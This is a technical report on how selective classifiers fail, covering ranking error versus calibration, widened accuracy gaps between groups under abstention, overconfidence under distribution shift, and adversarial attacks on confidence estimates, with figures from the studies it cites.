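# How selective classification fails: group disparities, distribution shift and overconfidence

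## How a model abstains, and what its confidence must get right

Selective classification lets a machine-learning classifier decline some cases. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole, or "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application. An ordinary classifier labels every input. A selective classifier also computes a number for each answer, called a confidence score, and gives the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and the case passes to a person or to whatever procedure the organisation used before.

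Organisations use abstention where a wrong answer is far worse than no answer, as it can be in medicine, finance and autonomous driving. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea to C. K. Chow, who proposed a reject option for character-recognition machines in 1957.

In a neural network, the usual confidence score is the largest softmax probability. The network produces one raw number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive fractions that add up to one, and the score is the fraction for the chosen label.

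Coverage is the fraction of cases the model answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. The accuracy-coverage curve plots selective accuracy against coverage as the threshold changes. At full coverage, the model never abstains, so its selective accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. Ideally, selective accuracy rises as coverage falls.

Abstaining on the least confident answers does not guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets eight right, and the threshold is then set so that it answers only the eight on which it is most confident. If the two errors have the lowest confidence scores, the model abstains on both and its selective accuracy is 100%. If both errors are among the eight most confident answers, the model instead abstains on two correct answers and gets six of eight right. Its selective accuracy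 is then 75%, lower than the 80% it had without abstaining.

Accuracy at full coverage is a weighted average of the model's accuracy on the cases it answers and the accuracy it would have had on the cases it withholds. Abstention therefore raises accuracy on the answered cases when the withheld answers are less accurate than average, and lowers it when they are more accurate. The effect depends on how the confidence score ranks the cases, and a score can rank them correctly across a whole population but incorrectly within one group.

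### The best possible curve and the gap below it

How well could a given model do if its ordering were perfect? Write *a* for its accuracy at full coverage and *c* for coverage. A perfect ordering puts every correct answer ahead of every error, so the best possible selective accuracy is

- 1, when *c* is at most *a*;
- *a*/*c*, when *c* is greater than *a*.

A model with 80% accuracy could answer at most 80% of cases without error. At higher coverage its answers must include some errors, so the ceiling on selective accuracy falls to 0.8/0.9, about 89%, at 90% coverage and to 80% at full coverage. Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap at each coverage as this ceiling minus the model's actual selective accuracy. In the ten-question example, the gap at 80% coverage is zero with the good ordering and 25 points with the bad one. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives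 a single figure, which this report calls the gap area; lower is better.

Rabanser and Papernot then bound the gap by a sum of terms, each with its own cause. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even an ideal classifier would sometimes get them wrong (Bayes noise). The model may be too simple to learn the right rule. The threshold and the accuracy estimate come from a finite sample, which adds an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For instance, with 1,000 validation cases and a target coverage of 80%, actual coverage will typically miss the target by about one percentage point. Training may stop short of the best solution, and deployment data may differ from the training data.

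The remaining term is ranking error, the accuracy lost because the confidence score does not order cases by how likely the answer is to be right. Let *q*(*x*) be the true probability that the model's answer to input *x* is correct. Let *A* be the fraction *c* of cases the model answers, and *B* the fraction *c* with the highest values of *q*. Then

ranking error at coverage *c* = E[ *q*(*X*) | *X* in *B* ] − E[ *q*(*X*) | *X* in *A* ],

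where E[ · | · ] is an average over the cases named after the bar. The formula compares the cases the model should have answered with the ones it did answer. Ranking error is never negative, and it is zero when the two sets coincide.

Ranking error can account for none of the gap or all of it. If every answer has the same 80% chance of being right, no ordering is better than any other and ranking error is zero, but at 80% coverage the gap is still 20 points, all of it from noise. If the input always determines the correct label, each answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so sorting by *q* reproduces the best possible curve and the entire gap is ranking error. A weak model then does worse both because it is less accurate and because it orders its answers less well. The separate term for model simplicity loosens the bound without adding to the gap, so the sum of the terms does not exactly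 account for the gap.

Rabanser and Papernot's measurements do show that noise and capacity matter. They tested Gemma 3, a Google language model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The gap area was 0.107 for the version with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the version with 12 billion. When they split the questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers, the smaller model's gap area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Part of that difference arises because a model that is nearly always right has few errors to rank too high in confidence.

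### Calibration is a different property

The obvious response to an untrustworthy confidence score is to calibrate it. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size.

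A well-calibrated model can still fail to rank its correct answers above its errors. A model that attaches 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Another model might attach 99% to each correct answer and 98% to each error. It is badly overconfident, meaning that its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy, but a threshold of 98.5% separates all its errors from its correct answers. Calibration still helps in choosing the threshold. Someone who wants answers only when the chance of error is below 5% can rely on a 95% threshold only if the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

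Most recalibration happens after training, through a function that converts old scores into new ones. If the function preserves order, the most confident 80% of cases stay the same, so at that or any other coverage the model answers the same questions and makes the same mistakes. Some methods, such as histogram binning, lose information. Histogram binning gives every score within a range the same new value, so the choice among those cases is effectively random.

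Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides every logit by one constant *T* before applying the softmax. This preserves the order of cases when there are two labels, but can change it when there are three or more, because the confidence then also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two inputs with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At *T* = 1 the inputs' confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At *T* = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks first.

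They argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs tie only at isolated temperatures. But a pair that swaps at one temperature can stay swapped at all higher ones, so the measurements are better evidence. Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) compares four ways of obtaining confidence on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, using three networks of increasing capacity. Two of the methods are plain softmax and temperature scaling. The others are self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain examples as training proceeds, and an ensemble, which averages the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points. Each cell gives the gap area, then the calibration error.

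| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

The small network is the clearest case, because temperature scaling removed about 94% of its calibration error but did not change the gap. The ensemble had more than twice the calibration error of the temperature-scaled network, yet it cut the gap by about a quarter. On the larger networks, ensembling cut the gap by a fifth or less. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 reduced the gap area far more than any change of score did, from 0.086 to 0.033.

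The ensemble result should be interpreted with some care because averaging five networks changes the answers as well as their ranking. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge the same confounding in self-adaptive training and similar methods, which change both ranking and full-coverage accuracy. Their advice on remedies has also changed. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* lists some forms of binning, and vector scaling (which adjusts the logits with a learned linear map), among the ways to improve ranking. The later paper warns against histogram binning and vector scaling, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed in which these methods consistently made ranking worse.

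A practical test for remaining ranking error is to train a second, small network to predict the model's mistakes from the model's internal features. If it predicts them better than the model's own confidence does, the model holds information about its errors that its confidence score leaves out. Rabanser and Papernot tried this with ResNet-18 on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the second network gained almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, it gained a good deal over both plain and temperature-scaled softmax, but little over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On a harder task, telling 196 types of car apart, it gained little over the ensemble but more over the other methods.

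### Does training a model to abstain help?

Most of these methods add a threshold to a model trained only to answer. Self-adaptive training is the exception, because the network also learns an extra label for abstaining. One might expect better results from training a model to decide when to abstain. Developers of language models have done this to reduce confident false statements. One such method, TruthRL, gives the model a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error.

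Comparing such a model with a thresholded one is harder than it sounds. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy makes fewer false statements than one that answers 80% of them with 90% accuracy, but the second might do just as well if it kept only its most confident 5%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore set the threshold so that both models answered the same fraction of questions. They also split the error rate on answered questions (one minus selective accuracy) into parts:

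error rate = *r*/*c* − *g* − *d*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

Here *r* is the starting model's error rate with no abstention, *g* is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, per question answered, and *d* is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. In the ten-question example, *r* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and training changes no answers, so *r*/*c* is 0.25. If the model withholds its two errors, *d* is 1 and the error rate is zero. If it withholds two correct answers instead, *d* is 0 and the error rate is 25%.

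They applied this to three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. When the confidence score was the average log-probability of the words in the answer, 59.47% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, against 84.29% for TruthRL. TruthRL's advantage in abstaining disappeared when the score was semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. With that score, the figure rose from 59.47% to 84.64%. TruthRL's remaining advantage, *g*, came from having become better at answering. It averaged 5.07% and was positive in all nine combinations of model and question set.

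Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) reached much the same conclusion in an earlier study of image classifiers, *Towards Better Selective Classification*. They attributed the advantage of networks with a dedicated abstention component to a classifier that generalises better, and got better results by selecting on the classifier's own scores instead.

If the gain comes from better answering, ordinary training for accuracy followed by a confidence threshold should do as well. Zhang and colleagues also tested this, taking the confidence score from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. At equal coverage, this combination had a mean error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its advantage was about 5 points on Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, but it was slightly worse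 on average on the other two. The result therefore supports the claim that the combination is about as good as TruthRL more firmly than the claim that it is better. It is still unknown whether the result holds for much larger models or for tasks other than recalling facts.

One clear advantage of the thresholded model is that its operator can change the coverage at will. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on questions about obscure facts, the model answered 46% of questions under the highest reward for abstaining and 38% under the lowest, the opposite of what the reward should produce.

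Training for accuracy raised the share of correct answers in every setting, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made confidence a worse guide to which answers were correct, most visibly in the Llama model. The probe was much less affected because the researchers refitted it to the retrained model. A developer who improves a model and keeps the old confidence score may therefore get more correct answers but find it harder to tell which ones are correct.

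## Why abstaining can widen accuracy gaps between groups

When ranking error is concentrated in one group, raising the threshold can make the model more accurate on average but less accurate for that group. When abstention raises average accuracy, it withholds wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Expecting the group with the most wrong answers to gain the most from this assumes that the confidence score has no bias between groups, as the Stanford AI Lab explains in an account of its researchers' work on the problem.

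*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses five datasets with a spurious correlation, meaning a clue that usually points to the right label but has no necessary connection with it. One task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so a drain in the image strongly suggests that the patient has it. A model that relies on the drain does well on treated patients but misses those who have fluid and no drain yet. These patients may be undiagnosed, so they most need the model to be right. If the model confidently labels them healthy, it will not abstain and refer them to a doctor.

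Jones and colleagues treated each combination of label and clue as a group, such as "fluid, no device". They trained networks in the standard way, to minimise average loss (a measure of error that is large for confident mistakes). The networks never received the group labels. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage.

| Dataset | Task | Usual worst group | Its accuracy as coverage falls |
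|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not, from photos | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Waterbirds on land backgrounds | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion, from X-rays | Effusion without a support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Toxic comments mentioning Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Neutral pairs with words such as "never" | Rises slowly |

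Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On CelebA the worst group's accuracy fell, so within that group the more confident answers were more often wrong. On three other datasets the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and it never gained more than 10 points until coverage was so low that the estimates became noisy. Even on MultiNLI, where every group's accuracy rose, the gap widened. When the model answered half the cases, the worst group's accuracy had risen from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. The worst group's error rate therefore went from about one and a half times the next-worst group's to five times.

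The choice of confidence score made little difference. Jones and colleagues used the softmax probability in their main experiments, then repeated them with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and treats an answer as more confident when its probability varies less between runs. The pattern was the same, though the results were slightly worse.

Jones and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, datasets on which earlier work had shown that models rely on the clues. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and for CheXpert-device they selected training X-rays so that device and diagnosis matched 90% of the time. The results therefore show that abstention can widen gaps, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use. The networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BERT) were standard in 2020 and are now small and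 dated.

### Margins explain which groups gain

Whether a group gains depends on its margins. The margin of a case is the model's confidence if its answer is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Jones and colleagues measure confidence as half the log-odds of the chosen label, so a confidence of 0 means a probability of 50% in a two-label task and a confidence of 1 means about 88%. At threshold *t*, the model answers correctly when the margin is at least *t*, answers wrongly when it is −*t* or lower, and abstains in between. If *F*(*t*) is the fraction of cases with margins up to *t*, then

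selective accuracy at threshold *t* = (1 − *F*(*t*)) / (*F*(−*t*) + 1 − *F*(*t*)).

The numerator is the fraction of cases the model answers correctly, and the denominator is its coverage.

Suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups. The small group makes up 10% of cases and has a mean margin of −0.5, while the large group makes up the other 90% and has a mean margin of 1.5. The table gives the outcome for 1,000 cases, with counts rounded.

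| | Small group | Large group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong, threshold 0 | 31 / 69 | 840 / 60 | 871 / 129 |
| Accuracy, threshold 0 | 30.9% | 93.3% | 87.1% |
| Right / wrong, threshold 1 | 7 / 31 | 622 / 6 | 629 / 36 |
| Accuracy, threshold 1 | 17.8% | 99.1% | 94.5% |
| Coverage, threshold 1 | 38% | 70% | 67% |

The threshold worked much better for the large group than for the small one, although the last column alone would suggest that it worked very well. It removed 91% of the large group's errors and 26% of its right answers. In the small group, it removed 55% of the errors and 78% of the right answers, because most of those right answers had low confidence. The small group is a tenth of the population but accounts for about 85% of the remaining errors. The model also answers a far smaller share of its cases, which affects whoever has to handle the rest.

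Jones and colleagues prove when this happens. A small increase in the threshold raises accuracy if it removes a larger fraction of the remaining errors than of the remaining right answers. With *f* for the density of margins, the condition is

*f*(−*t*)/*F*(−*t*) ≥ *f*(*t*)/(1 − *F*(*t*)).

Their Proposition 1 applies to symmetric margin distributions that are "left-log-concave". This means that as one moves left from the mean in equal steps, each step cuts off at least as large a fraction of the remaining tail as the step before. Normal distributions have this property, and so do symmetric mixtures of two normals with the same spread. For such distributions, as the threshold rises, selective accuracy never falls if accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and never rises if it is below 50%.

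The errors left after applying a threshold form the left tail of the distribution, and the remaining correct answers form the right tail. When the centre of the distribution is above zero, the errors are further from the centre, where the tail thins out faster, so raising the threshold removes them at a higher rate. The correct answers are further out and are removed faster when the centre is below zero, as it is for both the small group in the example and the worst group on CelebA.

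Margin distributions in real data are often skewed. A second proposition extends the result to skewed distributions, but only where the skew pushes accuracy in the direction it was already going. It does not cover the worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, which had more than 50% accuracy at full coverage but a long tail of confident errors. Their accuracy first rose and then fell as coverage shrank. Jones and colleagues leave open which kinds of distribution produce this pattern.

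### Comparing with abstention that ignores groups

The worst group starts with more errors, so some gap would remain even if abstention treated every group alike. To separate the effect of this starting difference from that of unequal abstention, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, they counted the right and wrong answers the real classifier gave. They then randomly drew the same number of each from the right and wrong answers the model would give at full coverage. The reference has the same average accuracy and coverage as the real classifier, but group membership doesn't affect the chance that a right or wrong answer is kept. It can't be deployed, because the draw requires knowing which answers are right.

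In the example, the threshold of 1 keeps 72% of all right answers and 28% of all wrong ones. If those rates held in the small group, about 22 right answers and 19 wrong ones would remain, an accuracy of 53%. A confidence score that was equally informative across groups would therefore have raised the small group's accuracy by more than 20 points. The actual score lowered it by 13 points, to 17.8%.

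On all five datasets, the real classifiers fell well below the reference for the worst group. Two further propositions suggest why this is common. Proposition 3 covers worst groups with more than 50% accuracy at full coverage. To match or beat the reference at every threshold, such a group must satisfy

*f*<sub>others</sub>(0)/*f*<sub>worst</sub>(0) ≤ (error rate of others)/(error rate of worst group),

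where *f*(0) is the density of margins at zero and the error rates are those at full coverage. These are the answers the model gives up first. If the worst group has an error rate of 30% and everyone else 5%, near-zero margins must be at least six times as dense in the worst group. The wider the initial gap, the harder this is to meet. When Jones and colleagues simulated pairs of groups with normal margins, the worst group fell below the reference under most settings. It beat the reference in some cases, notably where its margins were less spread out than the other group's.

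The small group in the example starts below 50% accuracy, so Proposition 3 does not apply to it, but Proposition 4 does. It covers two groups whose margin distributions have the same log-concave shape (a normal curve, for instance) and differ only by a shift. Under these conditions, the worse group does no better than the reference at any threshold. As the threshold rises, its share of the remaining errors grows and its share of the remaining correct answers shrinks, whereas both shares stay fixed under the reference. In the example, the small group's share of errors rises from 53% to 85%, and its share of correct answers falls from 3.5% to 1.1%. The margins in CheXpert-device were close to this pattern.

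Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, found mixed results in a more recent test of three vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible labels. They did no further training, so the models could not have learned the link between bird and background from the Waterbirds training set. The confidence score was the difference between the two highest logits. With the threshold set for 80% coverage, the worst group's error rate on Waterbirds was clearly above the reference in five of six set-ups. With OpenAI's CLIP and a list of bird species as the descriptions, it was 28.1%, against a reference of 22.7%. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, the worst context's error rate was not clearly above the reference.

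Changing the confidence score helped on only one dataset. When Sahoo and colleagues used the highest logit alone, the excess on Waterbirds disappeared, but the error rate over all answered cases rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points with the species descriptions. On NICO++, the same change raised the worst group's error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Operators would have to test a score on their own groups and data before trusting it.

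### Training for the worst group

A large accuracy gap at full coverage makes a fair result harder to reach, so one remedy is to close that gap before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. With these models, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO targets only loss at full coverage, but it also made the worst group's margins, which abstention depends on, much more like those of the other groups.

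There were exceptions at very low coverage. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell in two groups once the model answered fewer than 1% of their cases. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples from those groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 were mislabeled in the dataset, so the fall may reflect labeling errors more than model errors.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for the cases the model is later used on. These labels can be expensive, and someone has to know in advance which groups matter. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared different ways of dividing the same datasets into groups, and some divisions made group DRO's worst-group accuracy lower than the baseline's. Group DRO also doesn't always close the gap at full coverage. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025)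 reports that its worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds, against an average of 93.5%, but 70.0% on CivilComments, against an average of 89.9%.

Group DRO can also lower a model's confidence. In one test in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), it took a network from misclassifying nearly all minority cases to getting about half of them right, but confidence scores fell, as did accuracy for the majority groups. If an operator kept the old confidence threshold after such a change, the model would answer fewer cases.

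In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on 160,000 online comments. With standard training, abstention cut the overall error rate from 5.35% at full coverage to 0.75% at 70% coverage, but the error rate for comments that mention white people stayed at 14% or more at every coverage. Many of these errors were harmless comments that the model classified as toxic with high confidence, such as one describing a man's skin as white, which it scored at 0.91. The gaps for comments mentioning women or men nearly closed. When the model was trained with group DRO instead, the overall error rate rose as it abstained more.

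That last result contradicts what Jones and colleagues found on comments from the same source, and it should be treated with caution. The test set had only 276 comments mentioning white people. More importantly, the training may not have focused on the worst groups as group DRO should, since Surana reports that comments mentioning no identity still held 83% of the group weight. Surana attributes the failure to poor calibration, but poor calibration alone does not necessarily make a model more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Still, the experiment shows that developers cannot assume group DRO will make abstention safe, and that they should check the accuracy-coverage curve for each group after training.

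### Making a score mean the same thing in every group

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, start with the confidence score. A neural network turns each input into internal features and bases its answer on them. The features are "sufficient" if, once they are known, also knowing a case's group doesn't help predict its label. Two loan applicants with the same features would then have the same chance of repaying, whatever their sex.

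With sufficient features, a confidence score can be calibrated within each group, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in every group. Raising the confidence threshold then withholds the least confident answers, which are also the least accurate in each group, so no group's accuracy on the remaining answers can fall. Calibration across the whole population doesn't guarantee this, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the result to regression. With sufficient features, each group's mean squared error falls as coverage falls, provided the model predicts the conditional mean and abstains where the conditional variance is high.

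Features are rarely sufficient by themselves, so Lee and colleagues add a penalty during training. They fit a separate classifier for each group on top of the shared features. For each training case, they compare how well the label is predicted by its own group's classifier and by a randomly chosen group's classifier. The two should do equally well if the features are sufficient, and the penalty grows with the difference. This method, too, needs group labels in training.

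They compared it with standard training and group DRO on four datasets, each divided into two groups. Their main measure was precision, the fraction of cases labelled positive that really are positive. The table's first figure is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (higher is better), and the second is the area between the two groups' precision curves (lower is better).

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Sufficiency penalty |
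|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by sex) | 0.931 / 0.220 | 0.911 / 0.116 | 0.887 / 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.852 / 0.094 | 0.965 / 0.018 | 0.975 / 0.013 |
| CivilComments | 0.888 / 0.026 | 0.944 / 0.013 | 0.943 / 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.929 / 0.064 | 0.933 / 0.080 | 0.934 / 0.031 |

The penalty gave the smallest gap on every dataset. On Adult, drawn from the 1994 US census, it removed about 90% of the gap but lowered average accuracy by more than four points. Adult was an extreme case because the researchers had deleted all but 50 of the high earners of one sex to create a strong bias. On the other three datasets, average accuracy was about the same as with group DRO or slightly better.

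The guarantee holds only to the extent that the features are sufficient, and a penalty makes them approximately sufficient at best. Later processing can also undo sufficiency. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that turning scores into yes-or-no decisions does not generally preserve sufficiency, and that with several groups there may be no decision rule that satisfies it exactly.

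The method is also limited in which groups it can protect. Lee and colleagues group patients by whether they have a support device, whereas Jones and colleagues group them by both device and diagnosis. Sufficiency usually cannot hold for the second kind of group, because the group reveals the diagnosis, so the features would have to determine the diagnosis completely. Accuracy could therefore rise among all patients without a device while falling among those of them who have fluid around the lung. Precision would not reveal this fall, because it counts only patients whom the model labels as having the condition, which excludes the untreated patients the model misses.

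## Overconfidence on shifted, tampered and unanswerable inputs

Operators usually set a confidence threshold on past cases and then apply it to new ones. This can fail in two ways under distribution shift, when new data differ from the training data. In a threshold failure, confidence still ranks cases well, but accuracy is lower at each confidence level, so the old threshold lets through more errors. In a ranking failure, confident answers are no more accurate than the rest, so no threshold helps.

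Suppose a model assigns 1,000 cases to three levels of confidence, and the operator accepts answers with high or medium confidence.

| Confidence | Cases | Accuracy on old data | After a threshold failure | After a ranking failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| Medium | 300 | 90% | 70% | 74% |
| Low | 200 | 60% | 40% | 74% |
| Answered (high and medium) | 800 | 95% | 82.5% | 74% |

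Both shifts lower accuracy at full coverage from 88% to 74%. After the threshold failure, the operator can restore 90% accuracy by answering only the high-confidence cases, which reduces coverage to 50%. After the ranking failure, accuracy is 74% at every threshold, so the operator needs a different score or a better model. Coverage stays at 80% in all three columns, so someone who monitors only confidence and coverage would notice neither problem. Detecting them requires some labelled cases from the new setting.

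### Clouds, hospitals and missing video frames

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on satellite and aerial images. They used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one used random filters. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each for four datasets with 10 to 45 categories. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities. They calibrated only on clean images, 400 per dataset, because an operator would rarely have labelled examples of the bad conditions in advance.

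Mean accuracy across all encoders and datasets fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 under moderate cloud (severity 3), and almost every model became overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues also measured excess error, also called the gap area, which is the average shortfall below the best possible accuracy-coverage curve.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Gap area | Gap area if the ranking were random |
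|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.148 | 0.35 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The last column compares the gap areas with those of a random ranking, for which selective accuracy would equal the full-coverage accuracy *a* at every coverage and the gap area would be −*a* ln *a*. The values are approximate because they use the mean accuracy of models that differ. Under cloud, confidence became much less useful for ranking predictions, but it was still better than a random ranking. The gap was about a quarter of the random level on clean images, half of it under moderate cloud and 70% under the heaviest cloud.

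Lehmann and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that abstention cannot avoid confident errors. They found that as corruption became more severe, the accuracy gained by withholding the least confident 10% of answers shrank to zero, and turned slightly negative for a few models. Some of that decline was unavoidable, because when a model is right 34% of the time, even a perfect ranking would gain only 4 points, compared with 9 points on clean images. The practical problem is still serious. A model that is wrong about two thirds of the images would have to abstain on most of them, and its confidence scores are a poor guide to when this is needed.

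Recalibration by temperature scaling did not help the satellite-trained encoders under moderate cloud, where their mean calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat at that severity, but they made calibration worse for one encoder under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many possible decision rules, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. An operator also could not have used calibration on clean images to pick a safe model beforehand, because the encoders' ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderate cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order).

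As a group, the satellite-trained encoders were more overconfident for every type and severity of corruption. Their features changed less as the image got worse, which may have kept the classifier's confidence high. This is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, had similarly stable features but was the least overconfident of all. The corruptions were also simulated, and training the encoders further on each task might have changed the results.

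Rabanser and Papernot tested a natural shift with Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset in which the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. The accuracy-coverage curve fell further below its ceiling at the new hospital. The same happened on CIFAR-10 as they applied stronger artificial corruptions. Lower accuracy widens this gap by itself, so the result does not show how much of the widening came from worse ranking. Rabanser and Papernot recommend combining abstention with a separate check for shift, or with a score that still ranks predictions well under shift.

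A confidence threshold sometimes keeps the error rate steady under shift. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with 15 to 18 frames from each video and then with six. The model reported its own confidence with each answer, and in both conditions that confidence tended to be higher for correct answers. At a threshold of 0.71, the model answered 63.7% of questions in the first condition, with an error rate of 9.4%, and 53.7% in the second, with an error rate of 9.3%.

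Ortiz nevertheless calls the model overconfident, because removing two thirds of the frames lowered its mean reported confidence only from 0.832 to 0.804. But many of the frames were evidently redundant, since the error rate without a threshold rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. A calibrated model's confidence should fall by as much as its accuracy, which need not fall in proportion to the number of frames.

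Another test gives better support for Ortiz's worry. When the six frames came only from the first half of the video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the mean probability of the chosen option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 9 points, up from about 5. (This test used a simpler prompt, so its accuracies are not comparable with the earlier ones.) This is a mild threshold failure in a single model that is now old.

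### Tampered inputs

Deliberate tampering with inputs can do more harm than natural changes such as cloud. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that very small changes to photographs can make a classifier more confident in its errors than in its correct answers. The changes don't alter the answers themselves, so an operator who monitors accuracy sees nothing unusual.

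The researchers used ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, to test networks that were standard at the time. The attack raised ResNet-50's error rate on answered cases, averaged over all coverages, from 7.0% to 45.7% without using any knowledge of the network's internals. Ranking the answers at random would have given 24%, so ranking them by confidence had become worse than chance. With full access to another network, EfficientNet-B0, they made almost all of the most confident 20% of its answers wrong, while its accuracy remained 77.7%.

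Other confidence scores were vulnerable too. An ensemble of five networks was less affected than a single network, but its average error still rose from 6.4% to between 29% and 38%. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain during training. In one version, the error rate on answered cases rose from 0.67% to 8.29%.

The attack requires the true labels, which tell the attacker which answers should gain confidence and which should lose it. An attacker with a more accurate model could use that model's answers instead. One who only wants a particular answer accepted, such as approval of a loan, would not need the true labels.

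The usual defence against tampering is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Galil and El-Yaniv found that a standard version gave little protection against their attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) examined how six such methods affect abstention on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It reports the share of all cases that a model answers wrongly, averaged over all coverages, so lower is better.

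Greater resistance to attack did not reliably improve the ranking. In one set of runs on CIFAR-10, the TRADES method classified 52.9% of attacked images correctly, against 51.6% for basic adversarial training, but its average share of wrong answers was higher, at 12.8% against 12.3%. Since better accuracy by itself would lower this figure, TRADES must have ranked its answers less well. The differences are small, though. In the same runs, the two existing methods with the highest accuracy under attack also had the lowest shares of wrong answers, so robustness and ranking are still loosely linked.

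Operators would notice the effect mainly as lower coverage. Under attack, three of the stronger methods could answer only 18% to 26% of cases while keeping the error rate at 5%.

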